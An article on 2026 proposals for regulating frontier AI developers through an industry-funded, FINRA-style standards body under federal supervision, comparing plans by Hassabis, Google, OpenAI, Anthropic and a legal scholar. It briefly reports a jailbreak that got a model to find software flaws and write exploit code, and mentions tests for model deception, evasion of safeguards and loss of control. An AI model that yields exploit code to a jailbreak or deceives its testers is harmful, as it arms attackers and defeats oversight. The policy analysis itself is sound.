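# Frontier AI developers' lobbying for self-regulation under government oversight

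## Self-regulation under supervision, and the American bodies involved

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, whose AI research arm is Google DeepMind. No federal statute requires them to pass a safety test before releasing a new model. During 2026 all three companies pressed the federal government for common standards, and much of the discussion came to centre on a body that the industry would pay for and largely run, supervised by a government agency. Supporters usually point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms in this way.

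People disagree about where the "frontier" begins. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes starting with any company that has a model whose training took 10^26 or more floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved). Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Anthropic has instead proposed financial thresholds for whole companies. The choice of threshold determines who pays for compliance and who gets a vote on the rules.

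### From self-regulation to direct regulation

Systems of regulation differ in who writes the rules, who approves them and who enforces them.

| | Writes the rules | Approves them | Enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The companies or their association | The same companies | The companies, on themselves |
| Supervised self-regulation | A private industry body | A government agency | The industry body, with appeal to the agency and then to court |
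| Direct regulation | A government agency | The same agency | The agency, with appeal to court |

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A supervised SRO does this under a government agency that can approve, change or reject the rules. Thomas points out that Congress has set up supervised SROs for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. Membership is compulsory, so a company can't leave to avoid a rule, and the rules have the force of law.

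This is also why the supervisor is legally necessary. Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American law, a private body's rules cannot take effect until the government approves them. Supervisors' powers beyond approval vary a good deal. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's SRO to propose a standard on a given subject, but according to Thomas it cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets and supervises FINRA, can rewrite an SRO's rules itself.

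The distinction between supervised self-regulation and direct regulation is less clear than the table suggests. Congress could let an ordinary agency collect fees from the industry, pay engineers market salaries and seat company experts on its committees. Thomas, who favours an SRO, concedes this and argues only that Congress never does it in practice.

### How FINRA works

A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public must register with the SEC and join a registered securities association, and FINRA is currently the only one. According to FINRA's guide for investors, its staff review a firm's plans, its systems and whether its people have a history of misconduct before it opens, and they review it again if it changes owners or adds a line of business. In April 2026, FINRA (2026) counted 156 large member firms and 2,847 small ones. A similar body for frontier AI developers would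 start with a tiny fraction of that many members.

Members pay for nearly everything FINRA does. FINRA (2026) budgeted for operating revenues of $1,623 million for the year. According to The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026), most of FINRA's funding comes from three regulatory fees; one rises with a firm's revenue and another with its trading. FINRA returned the $100 million in March 2026. It accounts for fines separately, and its board may release them only for specified purposes.

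FINRA's staff usually propose new rules, although the SEC, a member firm or an investor can also suggest one. The staff draft the text and estimate its economic effects, then typically take it to advisory committees through which member firms comment. The proposal then goes to the board, which may ask for public comment, normally for one or two months, or send it straight to the SEC.

The final decision then rests with the SEC, though it mostly works on text that somebody else wrote. SEC staff check whether the proposal is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and may ask for amendments. According to FINRA, the SEC then publishes the text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, generally with 21 days for comment, and has up to 240 days from publication to approve or disapprove it. Some changes take effect immediately, in which case the SEC has 60 days to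 decide whether to suspend them. The SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's existing rules, a power that Thomas says it rarely uses.

FINRA inspects every member firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest ones as often as every year. If examiners find a serious violation, the enforcement department files a complaint and a panel of three hears the case. The chair is a FINRA employee. The other two come mainly from a pool of current and former members of the industry, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The panel can suspend or ban a firm or order it to repay customers. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which puts the penalty on hold. It can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

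Courts have not settled how final FINRA's own decisions may be. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track proceeding before the firm could get a full SEC review, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed Alpine's further claim that FINRA's existence was unconstitutional, in part because FINRA "is subordinate to the SEC", according to the news site AltsWire. Both rulings rely on the fact that FINRA can exercise this much power over private firms only because a government agency can overrule it.

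FINRA's board has a public majority. In early 2026 FINRA said it had 12 public governors and 10 from industry. (FINRA's page on the board lists 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, so the twelfth may be the chief executive's.) Public governors may have no material business relationship with a brokerage or an SRO, but they may have worked in the industry or for its regulator. They include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. Member firms, grouped by size, elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors from a list drawn up by its own nominating committee, so neither the SEC nor the public chooses the public majority. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the SEC's oversight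 of FINRA every three years.

### CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum

AI has no equivalent of FINRA. The nearest public body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate. CAISI tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, assesses the capabilities of foreign models and helps to develop standards, but it has no statutory power to keep a model off the market. Thomas would turn the testing side of CAISI into the supervisor of an AI SRO, and OpenAI has also proposed building federal oversight around CAISI.

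The Frontier Model Forum is a private nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities and publish common practices for testing models and managing risks. Joining is voluntary and no agency approves what the Forum publishes, so this is pure self-regulation.

### Why the demand sharpened in mid-2026

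The Trump administration at first favored light regulation. In January 2025 the president revoked Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. AI models then became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos model in particular alarmed officials. The White House prepared an order on the review of new models, but on May 21, 2026 Trump declined to sign it, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

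Trump signed a revised version on June 2, with a limit of 30 days. Its text is in the Federal Register, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things:

- Develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
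- Design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

Under another clause of the order, nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Companies could therefore decline the pre-release review that the order set up, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available.

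Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department intervened much more bluntly, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is meant for selected partners in cyber defence. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

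The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and three models from competitors. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

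In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it objected to the directive, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

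In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time that Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 by previewing GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol, with roughly 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stood by in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI made the general release on July 9. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and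 ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A White House official denied that this amounted to a licence, telling Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the release that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide the timing. That is formally correct, at least for OpenAI, which received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a binding order. But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after its main competitor had lost its newest models overnight, so it is hard to regard the request as an ordinary voluntary test.

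Both companies called the interventions excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). By then the administration was considering a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that the heads of the three companies had also each published a proposal within five weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a FINRA for AI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases, and Altman wanted an international forum under American leadership. The demand for regulation predated the interventions, as Anthropic had already called publicly for a statutory process and Thomas had proposed an AI version of FINRA in April. But the interventions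 made the lack of fixed rules costly for the companies, which gave them a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure in addition to whatever safety reasons they already had.

### Regulatory capture

Much of the argument over these proposals concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The classic account, the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), treats regulation as something industries seek because the state can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or holding back substitute products. The benefits go to a few firms, each with a lot at stake, while the costs are spread thinly over many people who have little reason to follow the details. The firms therefore organize, while the public mostly does not. Capture in this sense can happen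 without bribery or bad faith, and to a government agency as well as an SRO. Later writers have used the term more broadly, including for regulators who depend on an industry's information or hope to work there.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order with testing and reporting requirements for AI developers.
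- **November 2023:** The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **June 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI.
- **May 21, 2026:** Trump declines to sign a draft order on government access to new models.
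- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs the revised order, with voluntary review.
- **June 12, 2026:** Export controls lead Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **June 26, 2026:** OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
- **June 30, 2026:** The government lifts the controls on Anthropic's models.
- **July 9, 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.
- **July 2026:** Hassabis publishes his proposal, and Bloomberg reports on the Bessent plan.
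- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
- **Early December 2026:** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

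## The case for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision

Demis Hassabis made the best-known case for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a personal essay of July 14, 2026. He writes that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is "probably only a few short years away". He is confident that people can deal with the technical risks if they have enough time. But he thinks that companies and countries are in a race that leaves too little time, and that models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them. He therefore wants a body that can keep up with new models and, if necessary, slow all the leading developers down together.

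### From voluntary review to a required pass

Under Hassabis's plan, the United States would set up a Standards Body, either as an SRO or as a public-private partnership with federal oversight. The industry would pay for most of it, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. The process would go like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets thresholds on them. A model that reaches the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
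2. The body encourages Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet key staff and fund safety research.
3. The labs voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and looks for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where the tests touch on national security.
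4. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", they could become compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

Models below the thresholds are exempt, which should exclude most startups and university projects. Models above them are included wherever they come from, and whether or not the developer publishes the trained parameters.

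The essay's wording sets 30 days as a maximum, so a lab could comply by handing over its model a week before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) instead described the period as at least 30 days.

At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the labs it is testing. Hassabis wants the body to eventually build its own "held-out" tests, which the labs would never see. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them well without making it safer, and secret questions make this harder. Hassabis also suggests revising the tests every quarter initially, so that the body can replace those that every new model passes.

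The essay mentions the slowdown in a single clause, which says the body could coordinate one among the Frontier Labs "if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide this or whether a lab could refuse. He gave more detail about the board in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The board would have an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award (computer science's most prestigious prize), alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. He had already briefed the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

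Other technology executives quickly supported him. Kahn names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, along with Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. According to The Information, the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Ashton Kutcher also approved. Altman and Elon Musk were less committal. Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Musk called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions".

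David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, said the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. His support is probably the most informative, since he has generally opposed anything that looks like licensing. It may also mean he expected the body to be lenient.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, was less satisfied. He told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start, but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Hassabis's essay mentions outside auditors, but it gives no date for making the system mandatory and doesn't name anyone who would decide whether the tests are good enough.

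### Who would test, and who could stop a release

Google had proposed a similar body three weeks earlier. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls it a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, and cites FINRA and the electricity grid's SRO as precedents. (It also cites the American Medical Association, which is an odd choice, because state boards license doctors and the association does not.)

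Hassabis runs Google's AI research arm, but his plan differs from the company's on what should happen before a model is released. Hassabis wants the body to test the model. Google would at first have each developer publish a safety framework that defines levels of risk and its response to each. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own framework, and an outside auditor would check compliance once a year. Audits against common technical standards would come later, once the FARO had adopted some, and Google wrote only that labs "could be required" to undergo them.

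Google would also restrict what auditors see and what the public learns. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, the audited lab could correct problems before the auditor finalized the report, and the report would go to the FARO confidentially. Google wants to protect trade secrets and keep security findings away from attackers, which is reasonable. But outsiders could not tell a lab that passed easily from one that fixed serious faults at the last minute.

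It is also unclear how binding the FARO would be. The white paper models it on private bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But when Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the paper, he wrote of "independent, voluntary audits" (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, would make CAISI a permanent agency with its own statute and budget rather than create an SRO. Once CAISI had the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model, and the developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.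 CAISI would also certify private assessors to examine developers periodically, including the models they use only internally.

| | Hassabis | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | Industry-funded Standards Body | Industry-funded FARO | CAISI, funded by Congress |
| Check before release | Tests by the body | Developer's attestation | Tests by CAISI, with a deadline |
| Compulsory? | Later, if the tests work | Unclear at first | Yes, once CAISI is ready |
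| Could a failed test keep a model off the market? | Yes, at the compulsory stage | Not specified | No |

OpenAI would thus have a public agency do the testing but give it no power to stop a release, while Hassabis would eventually give that power to an industry-funded body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup* points out that the deadline in OpenAI's plan makes the evaluation only as thorough as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI has too few engineers, developers can wait for the deadline to pass. The deadline protects companies from indefinite delays, but Congress could let the agency ask for more time in difficult cases, which OpenAI doesn't propose.

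OpenAI moved closer to Hassabis over the summer. In September, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company wanted mandatory national rules and would also build voluntary standards with other labs, "with or without government support". He added that these standards would complement federal safeguards, not replace them. Six days later, Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were developing an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. But Hassabis had wanted federal oversight from the beginning, and a body that went ahead without government support would be pure self-regulation for as long as it did so.

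### An international version

Altman has also proposed an international forum on AI. He raised the idea at the G7 summit in France in June, where the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Carney used to chair that board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis. In the Financial Times on July 1, Altman called for a "US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent experts and others to set standards and analyze risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He cited aviation safety, international financial rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents.

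The main incentive to join the forum is access to the technology. In *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic version of the op-ed, Altman (2026) explained that countries would become members by following the forum's rules. Their companies would undergo periodic audits and certification and in return get reliable access to advanced systems. This would have appealed to foreign governments that summer, since the Commerce Department had just barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Altman warned that without global standards, the only option left would be strict limits imposed by individual countries.

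But access is a reward for countries and companies that want to use frontier models, and the American developers already have them. Altman wrote that the forum could be "a governance mechanism over the labs" and restrain unsafe racing, but he did not explain what it could do to a lab that broke the rules. SiliconANGLE noted that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of what happens inside a data center. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends accepting the companies' offer with material changes, and cites the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for complementary national and international standards, again under American leadership.

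### Why an industry body rather than an agency

Constantin (2026) observed in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that by mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed on independent testing and on an American-led body, but not on the federal government's role. Amodei wanted a government agency to have the power to block a release. Several arguments support giving the work to an industry body, but some are stronger than others.

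One argument for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that it could borrow AI companies' own staff for its technical committees. Testing a frontier model takes engineers who know how such models are built, and most of them work for the companies. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a very good one, far more than the civil service pays. Higher pay would solve only part of the problem because, Thomas argues, much of what a regulator has to know about training and evaluation is either secret or known to insiders from experience.

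CAISI's recent history supports this. Kahn reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. If experience at a frontier lab disqualifies candidates, the government will have trouble finding people who know how to run its testing centre.

OpenAI thinks CAISI can be fixed by giving it special hiring powers like those behind the government's semiconductor program, competitive pay, and temporary posts for engineers from industry. An SRO wouldn't remove the need for such reforms, because its supervisor would need some of the same expertise to judge whether the industry has proposed a good test or an easy one. The supervisor could probably manage with fewer experts than a regulator that did all the testing itself.

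The companies also argue that an industry body would be faster. Thomas points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. In the interview *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker said that models advance every few months while a statute can stay fixed for years.

The SEC has up to 240 days to decide on an ordinary FINRA rule, which is a long time in AI. Thomas would therefore have the SRO copy FINRA's quicker procedure for minor changes, which take effect immediately. He counts updates to benchmarks and evaluation protocols as minor. That seems doubtful, because a small change to a pass mark can decide whether a model reaches the market. Letting such changes skip prior approval would make the SRO faster but remove supervision where its members have the most at stake.

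A third aim is to have one set of rules. Google argues that the federal government should lead on national security because it has the intelligence. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism," in which states try out safety laws, Congress adopts the common parts, and federal law then preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* adds that federal experts have access to classified systems and that states should not have to conduct highly technical reviews. This is a good reason for the federal government, rather than each state, to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. But the argument supports federal rules in general, and a federal agency would satisfy it as well as an SRO would. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that if Congress preempts state laws before the federal tests exist, there may be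 no working rules at all for a time.

Thomas puts the most weight on the race between companies. Two labs might each be deciding whether to spend an extra month on testing. If only one does, the other reaches customers first and finds it easier to raise money for its next model. Each lab is therefore better off skipping the month whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. A rule that binds both labs solves the problem because neither falls behind by testing.

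Thomas gives two examples. Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut its testing time before release. A company has an obvious motive to blame its competitors for a decision that also suits it commercially, so Anthropic's explanation isn't conclusive. Still, both decisions are what one would expect if the race works as he describes.

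This argument supports only a compulsory system. In a voluntary one, a lab that skips the review still gets to market first, which is the problem the companies already have. Hassabis could reply that nobody should make a test compulsory before it works, and that a voluntary stage would let the body find out whether it does. That is fair, but his plan's best argument still doesn't apply to its first stage. Even a compulsory American test would leave out developers who don't need American customers. Kahn gives the example of a government that builds a powerful model for its own military.

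Thomas also argues that lawsuits and insurance would be poor substitutes for a standards body. A company that caused a catastrophe would run out of money long before it had paid for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little, and a court would act only after the harm. Insurers would also struggle to cover very large losses. According to Thomas, the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and the government insures losses above that. He adds that even the European Union's AI Act, which is direct regulation, leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. If companies will help write the standards under either system, he would rather they did it through a formal public process than through lobbying.

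### How the law could set one up

Thomas describes the institution in far more detail than Hassabis or Google. For example, if a lab's new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the SRO's rules would require the lab to submit the results of further tests before release. If those results were inadequate, the lab would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the lab, with the force of federal law. The supervisor could go to court itself if the SRO did nothing.

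Membership would at first depend on the 10^26-operation threshold and later on a test of capability. Thomas would have the supervisor control the threshold, because existing members would want to set it in their own favor. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had structured themselves to stay just outside it. Hassabis would leave the thresholds to the Standards Body, and Google to either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

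Between April and July, Thomas dropped his proposal to give each member company a board seat and proposed that members fill the seats by election instead, since a company with a guaranteed seat can more easily push for rules that hurt its competitors. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas thinks this matters more since the Supreme Court case Trump v. Slaughter, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but cannot dismiss a private nonprofit's board.

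To join the board, an independent candidate would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas intends this rule to produce governors whom the industry respects. It also lets the industry reject any candidate it finds too strict, which somewhat weakens the protection the independent majority is supposed to provide. The supervisor could also veto candidates, but could not use the veto to put a stricter person on the board.

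The supervisor's strongest power would be to order the SRO to propose a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and to impose its own rule if the proposal was inadequate. Thomas reasons that an SRO without this pressure would write one set of rules to satisfy the statute and then stop. The prospect of the government writing a rule without them would give members a reason to keep working. To prevent a politicized supervisor from taking over the drafting, he would limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute, require public comment and stated reasons, and allow review in court.

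The private nondelegation doctrine requires the government to approve the rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Thomas adds that some courts have read the doctrine to require a supervisor that can edit the rules as well as accept or reject them. He also expects legal problems under the doctrine if only the SRO could enforce its rules, so the supervisor he proposes could enforce them too and would hear appeals from the SRO's decisions.

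The doctrine would start to matter for Hassabis's plan when the review became compulsory. A private body needs no legal authority to test a model that a company submits voluntarily. But if failing the test keeps the model off the market, a government agency has to back the rule with its authority. Hassabis calls for federal oversight but doesn't name the agency or its powers, so making review compulsory would require more than deciding that the tests are reliable. Thomas considers legislation essential for the complete system. He suggests that in the meantime the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that follow standards CAISI has approved. Companies would have good reason to join early, because the first participants would get to set norms that are likely to last and could disadvantage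 latecomers.

A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and the supervisor would approve the SRO's budget within limits set by law. The companies would pass the cost on to their customers. In April Thomas had wanted the labs to pay fees directly. A levy would spread the cost over everyone who runs models on American infrastructure and give any single developer less influence over the budget. But Google is both a frontier developer and a large seller of computing power, so some of the money would still pass through a company that the SRO regulates.

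### What the designs leave open

A week after Hassabis's essay, three specialists examined the idea in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the council. They accepted that a body modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, then raised five questions its designers would have to settle, on independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

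Their concern about independence starts with who pays. They compare industry funding to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A public majority on the board is only a partial protection, because the public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Their remedy is to divide the work into three parts and fund each differently:

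- Only money from outside the industry pays for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- The companies pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Institutions with a record of public-interest work carry out the evaluations. The RAND research organization could supply expertise in national security, for example, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

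Neither Hassabis nor Google separates the funding like this. Thomas's levy would weaken any single developer's hold on the budget, but his SRO would still use one industry-funded budget both to write the rules and to examine companies against them. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to the remedy because Congress would pay for CAISI's work on standards, though developers would hire their own annual auditors, which brings back some of the credit-rating problem. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would supply the neutral money the remedy requires, and Thomas chose industry funding because he considers congressional appropriations unstable.

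National security is a harder problem for an AI body than for FINRA, whose examinations don't produce secrets of military value. A body that receives every leading model before release would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules from the start on which findings are made public, which go only to the lab and which are classified. The proposals deal with part of this. Google proposes security clearances for the FARO's staff and would leave existing government testing in place, Hassabis would bring in the national laboratories, and OpenAI would give CAISI access to classified computers. None sets out the three levels of disclosure.

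Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Google proposes reciprocity, in which countries accept each other's approvals, and Altman would give foreign governments representatives in his forum. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups on the American body itself. Google chose to leave jobs and privacy to ordinary law rather than the FARO, which keeps the body's task manageable but doesn't address the public's possible distrust.

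The proposals do better on access. Labs currently decide for each release what an outside tester may see. Nguyen and colleagues would put access and several years of funding into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either, and would include models that a company uses only internally. Thomas's compulsory examinations and OpenAI's periodic assessments also cover internal models. Hassabis's voluntary stage would leave decisions about access to the labs, and Google's auditors would mostly receive documents. To attract talent, all of the plans offer better pay. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't treat the job as a step toward working for a frontier developer.

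The remaining problem is measurement, which nobody has solved. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, test results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a certificate for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring continuously instead of relying on a single day's score. They also recommend describing early results as provisional. Google's procedural audits fit that advice reasonably well. Hassabis's plan is more vulnerable to the measurement problem, because his tests become compulsory only after they prove "effective and robust". If the science stays as unsettled as Nguyen and colleagues describe, a lab that preferred the voluntary stage could honestly argue for years that the tests were not ready.

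## The case for a public regulator that can block a release itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with Hassabis that outsiders should test frontier models before release. But he wants the government to be able to block a release from the start, rather than only after an industry body has shown that its tests work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He bases his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can fly passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later.

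In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good safety rules, so Anthropic went on to support laws that mainly required developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures. He now thinks the risks have arrived, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. President Trump's June order on voluntary testing went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Amodei welcomed the order but wanted the tests to be mandatory.

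### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

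The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Thomas's plan for an SRO, so more models would exceed it. But the financial condition exempts most small companies, including any that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that the necessary computing power may fall and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities, but doesn't explain whether the financial condition would still apply.

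Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. Within six months after the law is enacted, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, then publish a review that states any disagreement with the developer's conclusions.

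Anthropic is less definite about what should happen when an evaluator finds a serious danger. It offers lawmakers a menu of options and suggests that they could start with a lighter version. In the version it describes, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
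3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already on the market.

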